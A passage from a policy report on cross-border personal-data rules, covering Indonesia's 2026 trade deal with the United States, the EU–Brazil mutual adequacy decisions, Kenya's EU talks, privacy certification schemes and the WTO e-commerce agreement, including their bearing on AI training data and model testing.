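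The terms for health data are even vaguer. Kenya's agreement requires Kenyan co-authors on publications and leaves the sharing of any other benefits to separate agreements. If an American company had built a diagnostic model from the data, Kenya would have had to negotiate its share after handing the data over. Lemma suggests agreeing in advance on what countries receive for their data: access to AI tools, cheaper use of the resulting models, and research partnerships that build local skills. He also wants African states to negotiate as a bloc, an idea with some support in the African Union's common position on data. Washington has so far dealt with governments one at a time. It has also used leverage other than aid, winning data terms from Indonesia through tariff pressure.

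## The Indonesia–United States trade agreement and its personal-data clause

Indonesia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 19 February 2026. Indonesia promised to recognise American data protection as adequate, which would let companies send Indonesians' personal data to the United States without further safeguards. In return, the United States offered a lower tariff on Indonesian goods. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deal was based a day later. By early December the agreement had still not come into force.

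The two governments announced the data commitment in July 2025, as part of a framework for the deal. The framework set the American tariff at 19%, instead of the 32% President Trump had threatened. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet*, American companies had sought the digital changes for years, and they had some reason to complain. *Between Trade and Trust* (Rianto, 2025), a brief for the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, describes older Indonesian rules that left private companies unsure whether they had to keep data centres in the country. Other rules required consent and detailed reports for transfers abroad. In Rianto's view, the companies wanted clarity under Indonesia's new privacy law but were given a way to avoid it.

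### The digital-trade articles

The agreement has a main text and an annex of specific commitments, Annex III, each with its own Article 3.2 on data. Article 3.2 of the main text, available in the World Trade Institute's treaty database (WTI, *Indonesia*, 2026), obliges Indonesia to ensure electronic data transfers "across trusted borders with appropriate protection for the conduct of business". The agreement defines neither trusted borders nor appropriate protection, so this article alone would leave Indonesia a good deal of freedom.

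Article 3.2 of Annex III, which WTI also reproduces, is much more specific. It requires Indonesia to provide legal certainty for transfers of personal data to the United States by recognising it as a country "that provides adequate data protection under Indonesia's law". The clause has no exception for health records or fingerprints, no limit on what the recipient may do with the data, and no date for a review.

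Indonesia made several other digital commitments:

| Subject | What Indonesia may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Discriminate against US companies | Tax all companies alike |
| Source code and proprietary technology | Demand access as a condition of doing business | Demand source code for a specific investigation, or set conditions when the government is the buyer |
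| Payment data | Require processing in Indonesia, "particularly in the financial space" | Insist on immediate and complete access for its supervisors |
| Insurance data | Restrict US insurers' processing or storage abroad | – |
| News on digital platforms | Make US platforms pay publishers or share user data with them | – |
| Electronic transmissions | Charge customs duties | Charge internal taxes |

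The signed ban on data localisation covers processing, and mentions storage only for insurers. The word "particularly" leaves room to argue that the ban on local processing extends beyond finance. Press reports have made the ban sound broader than it is. Oktafian (2026), in *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US*, wrote that Indonesia could no longer force American companies to store or process data locally.

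### What the United States promised

Most of the American commitments concern tariffs. Besides the 19% rate, Indonesia obtained a zero rate on 1,819 products, including palm oil and cocoa, according to *Hard-Boiled Wonderland* (2026), a briefing by the Indonesian law firm Makarim & Taira S. The United States would also admit some Indonesian clothing at a zero rate, in quantities tied to US exports of cotton and other textile materials. The other American commitments are less firm. American lenders would "consider supporting" investment in Indonesia, and the United States "may" take Indonesian cooperation into account when it applies export controls.

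The United States made no commitments on data. It did not agree to recognise Indonesian privacy law or give Indonesians new rights over information American companies hold about them.

Two clauses affect Indonesia's dealings with other countries. Article 3.3 of the main text requires Indonesia to "communicate with" the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Oktafian's report words this as "consult", which would be a more demanding duty, but neither wording lets the United States veto an agreement. Article 5.3 is stronger, as it allows the United States to end its own agreement with Indonesia and restore the tariff rate it announced in April 2025 if Indonesia concludes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises those interests and consultations fail.

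Neither article defines essential interests, so in practice Washington would decide for itself what they are. It is also unclear whether "another country" includes a regional bloc. Indonesia has negotiated with other partners despite this uncertainty. Its chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said in November that American tariff policy had hastened a trade agreement with the European Union, according to Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026).

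### Indonesia's data protection law

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 permits companies to transfer personal data abroad on three grounds, which they must try in order. A company first checks whether the destination protects personal data at least as well as Indonesian law does. If the destination does not, the company must put adequate and binding safeguards in place. The company may rely on the consent of the people concerned only if it cannot provide those safeguards.

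The government took almost four years to write the detailed rules. It enacted Regulation 33 on 16 July 2026, and copies began to circulate among lawyers in late August. When the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia described them in Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates*, the State Secretariat had still not put the regulation on its website. The regulation gives a data protection authority a part in every tier:

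| Tier | What the company needs | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A destination with equal or better protection | Assesses countries and publishes a list |
| Safeguards | For example, standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules | Issues the clauses and approves the corporate rules in advance |
| Consent | A one-off transfer about a limited number of people, with a risk assessment and safeguards | Receives notice of the transfer |

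Indonesia had not yet created this authority as of September 2026, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). The government published a draft decree at the end of February 2026 under which the authority would report to the president through the communications ministry and start work with that ministry's staff, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. In July the government said it was finalising an agency that would work independently, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026).

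Companies have until 16 January 2027 to comply. After that they risk fines of up to 2% of annual revenue, although it is unclear who would impose them.

Suppose an online pharmacy in Jakarta wants to store its customer records with an American cloud company in February 2027. Unless the authority has started work by then, there will be no list of approved countries and no official contract clauses. The pharmacy could not rely on consent, because the transfers would happen every day. It could draft its own contract and hope that a future authority accepts it as a binding safeguard. Recognizing the United States would solve the problem at once, so Indonesian businesses also have a reason to want the clause.

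### Where the clause strains the law

The clause would place the United States in the first tier, but the law requires that placement to be based on an assessment. Rajah & Tann Asia's lawyers argue that a trade agreement cannot replace the authority's assessment, and they find it unclear how the government intends to reconcile the two. If the authority examined American law and found it inadequate, Indonesia would have to break either the agreement or its own statute, but if the authority could not reach that finding, the assessment would be a formality. An authority that answers to the president would also find it hard to contradict a promise his government had signed.

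A negative finding is quite possible. The United States has no general federal privacy law, only separate statutes for areas such as health care, finance, education and children's data. Much of an Indonesian's shopping or location history could fall outside all of them. State laws fill some of the gaps, but by Rianto's count from a July 2025 tracker, only 24 of the 50 states had passed or even drafted a comprehensive privacy law. Rianto also points to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' data from US companies.

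The European Union faced the same gaps when it assessed the United States, so it recognized only companies that join a certification scheme and kept the right to withdraw that recognition. Indonesia's clause covers the whole United States. Rianto recommends that Indonesia suspend the recognition and use contracts until the two governments agree on enforceable protections. That was sound advice in October 2025, but it depends almost as much as an adequacy decision does on the missing authority, which has to issue the standard clauses.

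The July 2025 announcement also prompted a challenge to the transfer rules in Indonesia's Constitutional Court, according to Conflict of Laws' *Cross Border Personal Data Transfers*. The court rejected it, holding that the three tiers were constitutional and that adequacy assessments were a matter for the executive. The ruling strengthens the government's claim to decide whether American protection is adequate, but it does not make that protection equivalent to Indonesia's, as the statute still requires.

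### The government's defence and its critics

The government has insisted from the start that transfers would comply with the privacy law, and Batam News Asia's *Indonesia-US Digital Pact* (2026) reports the same assurance from the coordinating economic ministry. Communications Minister Meutya Hafid told parliament in May that the government would not hand population data to the US government, and that the United States would still have to pass a formal assessment. Officials describe the flows as commercial, for uses such as online shopping, financial technology and cloud services.

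She is right that the clause lets companies send data, whereas the Kenyan health agreement gave a foreign government access to state systems. But this distinction protects people less than it seems to, because American agencies can demand data from the companies that receive it. Her second point is hard to reconcile with the text, in which Indonesia promises the recognition itself. An assessment with an open outcome would be consistent with the privacy law, but it would not give American companies the certainty promised in the clause.

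Rahman and Utomo (2026), in *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement*, object on principle, arguing that Indonesian law treats the protection of personal data as a constitutional right while the agreement treats the data as a commodity. They also fear economic exploitation and mass surveillance.

Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* is harsher. It argues that the clause forces Indonesia to ignore its own legal test, and it traces the digital commitments to lobbying by large technology companies. Public submissions to US negotiators support the point about lobbying. But Public Citizen overstates the limits on taxation when it describes a ban on taxing digital service providers, because the signed text forbids only taxes that discriminate against American providers.

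Critics have paid less attention to the rules that recognition would leave in place. Recognition would settle whether the United States is an acceptable destination for the data, but an Indonesian company would still need a lawful basis for using it. Under Regulation 33, the company may also have to assess the risks in advance, and the regulation's official notes list artificial intelligence as a technology that can trigger this duty. These rules bind a pharmacy in Jakarta, but they are much harder to enforce against an American developer that later obtains the pharmacy's records and trains a model on them.

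### The tariff ruling

Trump had imposed his "reciprocal" tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for national emergencies. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use the law to impose tariffs. He replaced them with a temporary tariff on all countries under a different law, and his administration then looked for a longer-lasting legal basis.

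| Date | US tariff on Indonesian goods without an exemption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 32% (threatened) | Emergency powers |
| July 2025 | 19% (agreed) | Emergency powers |
| After the ruling, February 2026 | 10%, for up to 150 days | Temporary tariff on all countries |
| July 2026 | 10% | Duty over forced labour |
| November 2026 | Up to 18% (proposed) | Investigation into excess industrial capacity |

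The agreement would have cut the duty on $100 of such goods from $32 to $19. After the ruling, the duty was $10 whether or not Indonesia ratified the agreement. Cabinet Secretary Teddy Indra Wijaya called the change "mathematically better" in the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia-United States Agreement Continues Despite U.S Supreme Court Ruling on Tariffs* (2026). The government nevertheless kept to the agreement, arguing that a deal between two countries had its own procedures. The ruling did not formally cancel the agreement, as Kurniawan explained in *US court ruling reshapes Indonesia's political calculus on reciprocal trade deal* (2026), but it weakened the reason for Indonesia's concessions.

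Public Citizen called the benefits to Indonesia illusory while the temporary tariff was in force. That judgement is less convincing now in one respect, because Washington has since rebuilt much of its leverage. The forced-labour duty came in July, and Juwita reported in *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty* (2026) that Jakarta was again asking for relief. The proposal of up to 18% followed on 25 November.

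The agreement would offer limited protection against such measures. Article 7.3 lets either side add tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, deal with import surges or protect its economic or national security. Indonesia could therefore recognise American data protection, keep every other promise and still face a new duty. The threat in Article 5.3 to restore the April 2025 tariff rate also looks weak now, because the court rejected the powers behind that rate and Washington would need another legal basis to restore it.

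### Signed but not in force

In February Airlangga said the agreement would take effect within 60 days of signing. Under the signed text, however, it takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. In Indonesia those procedures include submitting the agreement to the House of Representatives, which decides whether its own approval is necessary and whether ratification requires a law or only a presidential regulation.

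Indonesia had not ratified the agreement by 8 December 2026. Airlangga told reporters that day that he hoped to conclude it in December or January, after which the text would be ready for ratification, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes US reciprocal tariff deal by December or January* (2026). He gave Indonesia's tariff rate as 18%, so the two sides appear to have changed the 19% rate in the signed agreement. In the reported remarks, he did not mention any change to the data clause. If the governments exchanged notifications at the end of January, the usual waiting period would last until about the end of April, more than three months after Indonesian companies become liable to fines under Regulation 33.

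Malaysia reacted more sharply to the ruling. It was one of six countries to sign reciprocal trade deals with Washington before Indonesia, along with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador and Guatemala. In March 2026 a Malaysian minister declared his country's agreement "null and void". Makarim & Taira S. took this as an intention to withdraw, but the news article it cites reported confusion over the statement, and a minister's declaration is weaker than a formal notice of termination.

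Indonesia has an easier way out because it can leave the agreement unratified. Even after ratification, it could withdraw on 30 days' written notice. Withdrawal would stop later transfers from relying on the clause, but nothing in the agreement would make American companies return or delete the data they already had.

Malaysia obtained a footnote on its right to regulate in the public interest, which Indonesia's agreement lacks. Public Citizen considers the footnote too weak to protect a regulation from challenge.

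### AI safety in the agreement

The digital and security articles of the Indonesian agreement contain nothing on AI safety, such as joint model testing, exchange of test results or incident reporting. The nearest provision is a commitment to work with the United States on cybersecurity.

Public Citizen warns that the source-code article would hamper oversight of AI systems. The article would prevent Indonesia from demanding an American developer's code before letting it into the market. A regulator could still demand the code for a specific investigation, and a ministry buying an AI system could make access a condition of the purchase. The exception for investigations covers source code and the algorithms expressed in it, but does not mention a model's weights. A developer could argue that weights are "proprietary knowledge" and therefore protected from compulsory disclosure before launch.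 Indonesia could avoid that dispute by testing a model through the same interface that customers use.

The personal-data clause could help safety work by making it easier to send data from Indonesia to the United States. If an American AI model gave an Indonesian patient dangerous advice, a hospital could send the details to a US safety institute without first arranging contractual safeguards. The agreement would not require the institute to share its findings with Indonesia.

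Recent AI talks between the two countries have been about access to American technology. On 1 December 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the United States wanted to work with Indonesia on secure exports of AI systems, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). Two days earlier the chip maker Nvidia had ordered a halt to shipments to Indonesia and three of its neighbours, after the United States blacklisted several companies in the region. The trade agreement would oblige Indonesia to align with American export controls and share data about controlled goods, but would not guarantee it any chips.

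## Recognising another country's privacy law: the European Union and Brazil

In January 2026 the European Union and Brazil each declared the other's privacy law adequate, so companies, universities and public bodies can now send personal data in either direction without additional safeguards. Each assessed the other's law before recognising it, whereas Indonesia promised in its tariff deal with Washington to recognise American data protection before any regulator had assessed it.

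The European Union and Brazil recognise each other's privacy law through two decisions rather than a treaty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) governs data going to Brazil, and Resolution 32 of Brazil's National Data Protection Agency, the ANPD (2026), governs data going to Europe. A law firm's commentary, Kennedys' *EU*, describes the decisions as "separate, unilateral and legally autonomous", although the two authorities coordinated them and announced them together on 27 January.

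| | EU decision | Brazilian decision |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | EU to Brazil | Brazil to EU |
| Date | 26 January 2026 | 26 January 2026, in force the next day |
| Legal basis | Article 45 of the GDPR | Article 33 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) |
| Permitted recipients | Organisations subject to the LGPD | Organisations in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and the EU's own institutions |
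| Excluded | Recipients outside the scope of the LGPD | Transfers made only for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigation |
| First review | Around January 2030, then at least every four years | By 27 January 2030 |
| Withdrawal | The Commission may suspend, repeal or amend it, immediately if urgent | No express clause |

Some accounts, including *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* by Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark, date the Brazilian resolution to 27 January. That was the day it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.

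### What the Commission examined

The European test requires a foreign system to give "essentially equivalent" protection. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the foreign law need not be identical to EU law, so the Commission looks at the system as a whole, including how well it works in practice.

Its assessment began with individual rights. Brazilians can see, correct, delete and move their data, and can demand a review of fully automated decisions. Companies must fully answer access requests within 15 days. If a company refuses to explain an automated decision because the criteria are a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

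The ANPD has five directors, whom the president appoints for five years with the Senate's approval. The government can dismiss them only after a final criminal conviction or a disciplinary case. The agency had 141 staff at the end of 2023 and a budget of 18 million reais in 2025. It can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais, whereas the GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

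The European Commission credits Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, with "a strong record of enforcement". That is generous as far as fines go, since the first company the ANPD fined, a telecommunications firm, paid 14,400 reais. Its orders have had more force. In July 2024 it ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, to stop using personal data to train generative AI in all its products, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. The ANPD lifted the order the following month, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object.

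People can also go to court in Brazil, alone or as a group, and foreigners living abroad have the same constitutional protection as residents. In 2020 the Supreme Court suspended an executive order that would have given the national statistics institute the data of more than 200 million telephone subscribers. The judges used the case to recognise data protection as a fundamental right.

Access by police and intelligence agencies takes up 70 of the decision's 245 numbered paragraphs. Police generally need a judge's order before they can obtain personal data. A judge can authorise them to intercept communications only if they have no other way to solve the case, and for 15 days at a time. The intelligence agency, ABIN, has no legal power to collect data itself and relies on what other public bodies send it. A committee of Congress with full security clearance oversees its work.

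These safeguards have not always worked. In 2023 the Federal Police investigated ABIN over the use of a program called FirstMile to track people's phones without court orders. The safeguards' legal basis is also somewhat weak, because the LGPD exempts policing and state security from most of its rules. The Commission relies on Supreme Court rulings that the law's main principles still apply to those areas.

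The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave its opinion on the Commission's draft decision in November 2025. It found Brazilian law closely aligned with the GDPR but asked the Commission to clarify some points, including how Brazil uses data protection impact assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board adopted opinion on Commission draft implementing decision*. The final decision lists impact assessments among the matters the Commission will watch most closely, along with government access, sanctions, data breach notices and limits on transparency.

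### What Brazil examined in return

The ANPD opened its own assessment of the EU in October 2024. *Voto Nº 1/2026/DIR-IM/CD*, the vote of the director who led the case (Miola, 2026), sets out its reasoning. All four directors who voted were in favour (ANPD, *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo 1/2026*, 2026).

Miola reviewed much the same list of rights, security measures, regulators and courts, and reported no significant gaps in European law. The main risk he noted was that more than two dozen national regulators might apply the GDPR differently. He discussed European surveillance only briefly, noting that the GDPR does not cover national security and relying on the European Convention on Human Rights, court rulings and national constitutions for safeguards in that area.

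Brazil's decision excludes policing and defence mainly because of the state of Brazilian law. The EU has a separate directive on data in criminal investigations, but Brazil has only draft bills, so Miola thought a systematic comparison was not yet possible.

Miola was more wary about where European law is heading. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR's definition of personal data, add exceptions for sensitive data and alter the rules on using personal data for AI. His staff had not assessed the package because it was still a proposal, but he asked them to monitor it so that the ANPD could judge whether the adequacy finding still stood if the changes became law.

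### Sending Brazilian data to a European laboratory

Suppose a hospital group in São Paulo has removed the names from 10,000 discharge notes and wants to send them to a laboratory in Paris, which will fine-tune a medical model on them. The notes are still personal data under Brazilian law if somebody could identify the patients with reasonable effort, and a free-text note about a rare illness often makes that easy.

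Under Brazilian law, the hospital can send the notes abroad only if it has told patients the specific purpose, has a lawful ground for using the data, and has a valid transfer mechanism. The adequacy decision meets only the last of these conditions. Before January 2026 the hospital would have needed something like standard contractual clauses, as MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* points out, but it no longer does.

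The remaining two conditions are harder to meet. Patients gave their information for treatment, and training a commercial model is a different purpose. The hospital would have to show a link between the two and take account of what patients could legitimately expect. Health data is also sensitive data, and the ANPD's guidance rules out using it on the ground of "legitimate interest", which companies often rely on because it does not require consent. That leaves specific, separate consent, or a study by a research body that anonymises the data wherever possible. A university laboratory is therefore in a much better position than a start-up.

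The decision makes no difference for some datasets, because the LGPD forbids passing data used for health research to a third party "under any circumstances". If the notes already belonged to such a research database, the hospital could not send them to another organisation, whether in Paris or in Brazil. Giving the French engineers remote access to a server in São Paulo would not avoid the ban, because the ANPD treats access from abroad as a transfer.

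Once the notes reach Paris, the GDPR applies because the laboratory is in the EU, and the LGPD still applies because the data was collected in Brazil. If hackers stole the notes, the laboratory would normally have 72 hours to inform the French regulator. Under Brazilian rules, an organisation has three working days to notify both the ANPD and the patients of a serious breach. The laboratory would probably also need an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale use of health data.

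The two decisions do not settle what happens to the trained model. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, so some models may themselves fall under the GDPR. If either side withdrew its recognition, new transfers would need another mechanism, but neither decision would require a recipient to delete what it already had.

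Onward transfers are also unresolved. European rules would let the laboratory pass the notes to an American company certified under the EU's scheme, but Brazil did not recognise American protections as adequate in Resolution 32. The ANPD's transfer regulation requires protection to continue when data moves on to another country, but the agency would have trouble checking this once the notes had passed through Paris. A careful hospital would restrict onward transfers in its contract with the laboratory, even though it no longer needs a contract to make the first transfer lawful.

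Resolution 32 covers EU institutions, so the hospital could send 200 notes for safety testing to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It could not use the resolution to send the same notes to Britain's AI Security Institute, because Britain is outside the EU. The resolution also does not cover tests that serve only defence or state security. A test of medical advice would almost never fall under that exclusion, but a test of a model's usefulness to terrorists might, if it used personal data.

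The arrangement also lets a Brazilian institute import European records to test a model in Brazil, which is more than Kenya obtained in its health agreement with the United States. But adequacy only permits transfers. The hospital does not have to share its notes, and the AI Office does not have to tell the hospital what the test found. Neither decision provides for benefit sharing, so the hospital would have to negotiate free use of the model.

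### Kenya's talks with the European Union

Kenya hopes to be the next country to gain EU recognition. The EU announced the start of talks in May 2024 at a conference of African data protection authorities in Nairobi, where its deputy ambassador, Šimek, called the talks the first of their kind on the continent (*Opening remarks*). Kenya's Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, hoped for a decision in 2025, perhaps by the middle of the year (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*). In November 2025 a senior Commission official was still saying that recognition might come soon (Newman, 2025, *Kenya nears EU data protection 'adequacy' decision, official says*).

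A year later, on 16 November 2026, Kassait and the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, announced in Brussels that the technical negotiations had ended, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). The arrangement would again be mutual, with each side issuing a decision. As of 24 November, neither side had begun its formal adoption procedure, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*.

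Procedure is now holding Kenya up. On the European side, the Commission has to publish a draft, get the European Data Protection Board's opinion and win the member states' approval. The Commission published the draft for Brazil on 5 September 2025 and adopted the final version on 26 January 2026, a little under five months later. At that pace, a draft for Kenya published in January 2027 would become law in about June. The Commission did not explain in its announcement why the talks ran past Kassait's target.

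The High Court's judgment on the American health agreement came three weeks after the talks ended. It gives the European reviewers evidence that Kenyan courts will enforce data protection law against the government, but Kassait's office may have to explain why, as an independent regulator, it asked the judge to suspend the ruling. Kassait is leaving her post, so her successor will probably lead the office when the EU makes its decision.

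Kenyan businesses expect adequacy to bring them outsourcing work, such as handling European customers' accounts, and Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) also mentions better access to data for research. The Nairobi clinic from earlier might gain less, because adequacy would satisfy the transfer rules in Kenya's Data Protection Act but not the storage rule in its Digital Health Act. A European laboratory would still have difficulty obtaining the clinic's notes unless Kenya changed the Digital Health Act or added an exception.

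At the same meetings in November, the EU and Kenya agreed to link Kenyan developers with the EU's AI Factories for work on subjects such as African languages and farming. These centres give researchers and companies access to supercomputers. The EU and Kenya also agreed to explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and research institutes. These promises are loose, but Kenya would need computing power to use any data that flowed in.

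### Whose standards?

One objection to adequacy is that it spreads European law by rewarding countries that copy it. Miola himself writes that the GDPR strongly influenced the LGPD, which helped each side find the other's law familiar. In Kenya, TechTrends' *Kenya and the EU Align on Data Governance and AI* (2026) warns that regulatory design "is not neutral", because it carries assumptions about risk, privacy and competition that may not suit other countries.

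A related complaint is that only states with a strong regulator can qualify. Brazil passed its privacy law in 2018, made the ANPD independent in 2022 and won recognition in 2026. Indonesia, which still has no data protection authority, could not pass the European test today. The European Commission's *The EU and Brazil conclude agreements* lists the sixteen countries, territories and organisations recognised before Brazil. Most are rich countries or small European territories. The list includes Argentina and Uruguay but no African country.

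The trade gains from EU recognition are large enough to put pressure on countries without it. Ferracane and colleagues, cited by Miola, found that recognition raises a country's digital trade with the EU by about 7–9% relative to other trade. Digital trade between recognised countries also rises by nearly 9%, though part of that gain may come at the expense of countries outside the group. Brazil also benefits because about twenty other jurisdictions accept European adequacy decisions as sufficient under their own laws.

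The arrangement binds both sides, as its defenders say, though only in a limited sense. Brazil judged European law by Brazilian criteria, set its own exclusion and can reassess if the EU weakens the GDPR. Indonesia's agreement with the United States gives Indonesia nothing comparable. But each side is bound only by its own decision, and either could withdraw without breaking a treaty. Threatening to withdraw would also give the EU more leverage than Brazil, because the EU accounts for 18.3% of Brazil's trade and Brazil for a far smaller share of the EU's.

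Calling this legal export also understates Brazil's own role. Its legislature chose a European model six years before the ANPD opened its assessment, and its Supreme Court drew on German and EU law in the 2020 telephone case because the judges found the reasoning useful. The complaint about capacity is much harder to answer, because a poor state may protect data sensibly but lack the money for an agency that Brussels would consider independent and effective.

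Recognition can also be overturned. Anyone in the EU can complain to a national regulator, and the case can reach the Court of Justice, which struck down the Commission's decisions on the United States in 2015 and 2020. Companies that had relied on those decisions had to find another legal basis for their transfers. Routine reviews have had milder results. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) found that South Korea still gave adequate protection.

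### Certifying companies instead of countries

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum offers an alternative to assessing whole legal systems. Governments join the forum, but individual companies obtain approval. Seven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and the Philippines, set it up in 2022 to make an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation scheme available worldwide. The forum began issuing its own certificates in June 2025.

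A government that wants to join as a full member must show that it has a privacy regulator able to enforce the forum's rules. It then nominates at least one "accountability agent", usually a private certification firm. A company answers the agent's questionnaire, which covers 50 requirements on matters such as notice, security and access to data. The agent checks the answers and tells the company what to fix before issuing a certificate, which the company must renew every year. If the company breaks the rules, the agent can withdraw the certificate and the regulator can take action under national law.

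In mid-2025 the forum's nine members included two developing countries, the Philippines and Mexico, and Mauritius was one of four associates. Associates take part in the forum's work, but companies cannot obtain certificates through them. Brazil did not belong to the forum. Brazilian law allows transfers based on certificates, but only from certifiers that the ANPD has designated, so a forum certificate would not by itself let the São Paulo hospital send its notes abroad.

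Critics mainly argue that the standard is too low and the checking too weak. Companies pay the agents that certify them, which gives the agents a reason to be lenient. TRUSTe, the first American agent under the older scheme, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2014 over its other privacy seals, after failing to carry out annual checks in more than 1,000 cases. Customers also can't learn from a certificate whether police or intelligence agencies can demand the data, which the European Commission examined at length in Brazil's case. When the EU recognised Japan's privacy law in 2019, it did not let Japanese companies rely on certificates from the older scheme to send European data on to third countries.

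One advantage of certification for a developing country is that a competent company can qualify without waiting for its government to satisfy the EU, as long as the country has joined the scheme. But few companies have been interested. After a decade, the older scheme had certified only a few dozen, most of them American.

The slogan behind both approaches is "data free flow with trust", which Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe introduced in 2019. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed it at their Osaka summit that year, but India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out of the negotiations Japan launched alongside it. The G7 group of rich democracies took up the idea and in 2023 gave the follow-up work to the OECD, which now runs a community of experts on the subject. The most useful result so far is probably a 2022 OECD declaration on the limits its members observe when their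 police and security agencies demand personal data from companies. Miola cites that declaration among the safeguards he found in Europe. However, it provides no legal basis for exporting data such as a hospital record, and countries outside these groups have had little say in what "trust" requires.

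## The World Trade Organization and the missing rules on data flows

In March 2026, 67 of the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which they call the first global set of baseline rules on digital trade. It covers electronic signatures, invoices, spam and customs duties. It does not require anyone to let data cross a border, and it does not limit data localisation. The agreement is plurilateral, meaning that only some WTO members are part of it. The United States, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are outside it.

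### How the data rules dropped out

The negotiators had started with much larger plans. In 2019 the United States proposed clauses like those in its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which protect business data transfers and source code, and ban localisation. The European Union also wanted to ban localisation, but insisted that each government decide how to protect personal data. China wanted to focus on online trade in goods and argued that data flows had to respect security and national law.

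In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for the proposals on data flows, localisation and source code. Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, argued that the country should not bind itself by treaty while Congress was debating how to regulate data and large technology companies. Supporters of the withdrawal, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren, feared that companies would use the proposed rules to attack privacy and competition laws as trade barriers. Business groups and Senator Ron Wyden replied that the decision would help governments that censor the internet and hoard data.

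The withdrawal removed the proposals' main sponsor, but they might well have failed anyway. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which coordinated the talks, would have needed a text on data that both the European Union and China could sign. They concluded the talks in 2024 without one. The United States did not join the resulting agreement, objecting that it left too little freedom to act on national security.

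American policy on data flows has since changed again. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, cites an analysis of US tariff deals with nine trading partners, in which Washington sought commitments on data flows and other digital matters by threatening higher tariffs rather than by opening its own market. Indonesia's promise to recognise American data protection fits that pattern. A developing country that was glad to see data rules disappear from the WTO talks may therefore face them again in a bilateral negotiation, where it has fewer allies.

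### What the agreement contains

The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the full text. Many of its articles require parties only to "endeavour" to do something.

| Subject | Firm duty | Softer duty or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Have a legal framework that protects users of electronic commerce, and publish how people can seek remedies | Encourage compatibility between privacy systems, for example by recognising each other's |
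| Data transfers abroad | None | May restrict them to protect privacy, on one condition |
| Localisation and source code | None | None |
| Customs duties | Charge none on electronic transmissions between parties | May charge internal taxes |
| Government data already open to the public | None | Try to publish it in machine-readable form and not to restrict reuse unduly |
| Online consumers | Prohibit misleading and fraudulent selling | Try to ensure that goods and, where applicable, services are safe |
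| Cybersecurity | None | Try to build national capacity and share information |

The duty on personal data is easy to meet. A footnote accepts separate laws for separate industries, so even the American patchwork might pass.

Cross-border transfers of personal data appear only in an exception, Article 25. Parties may restrict them to protect privacy, provided their law offers "instruments enabling transfers under conditions of general application". Standard contractual clauses would qualify, because any company can use them on the same terms. A ministry that approved exports one by one without published criteria probably could not rely on the exception, but it would seldom need to, because the agreement does not require parties to let data out. A complaint is more likely under older WTO rules on services. A country that has promised foreign computing companies access to its market could face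 one if a localisation law shut them out. Jose notes that many developing countries have made few such promises for services supplied from abroad.

Most of the agreement's provisions also exclude information that a government holds or that someone else processes on its behalf, so they would not cover state health records of the kind Washington sought from Kenya.

The article on open government data has received little attention, but it is relevant to AI training. Suppose the Philippines, a participant, published a large set of anonymous health statistics and demanded a share of the income from any model trained on them. Another government could object, because parties are supposed to "endeavour" not to attach conditions that "unduly" restrict commercial use, including use in a new product. Its case would be weak, since "endeavour" only means that parties should try. A state that wants benefit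 sharing would be safer licensing data it has not yet opened to the public, because the article doesn't cover such data.

Each developing country can choose which provisions it needs more time to implement. It can take up to five years over these, and then extend the period by two years. Other parties cannot bring a dispute over those provisions in the meantime, and they cannot bring any dispute against a least-developed country for its first seven years. Richer parties also "agree to facilitate" technical assistance, but on mutually agreed terms, so a country such as Benin or Laos would have to negotiate for trainers and software. They must describe their aid programmes to a committee, but the text specifies no sum of money.

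### The ban on customs duties

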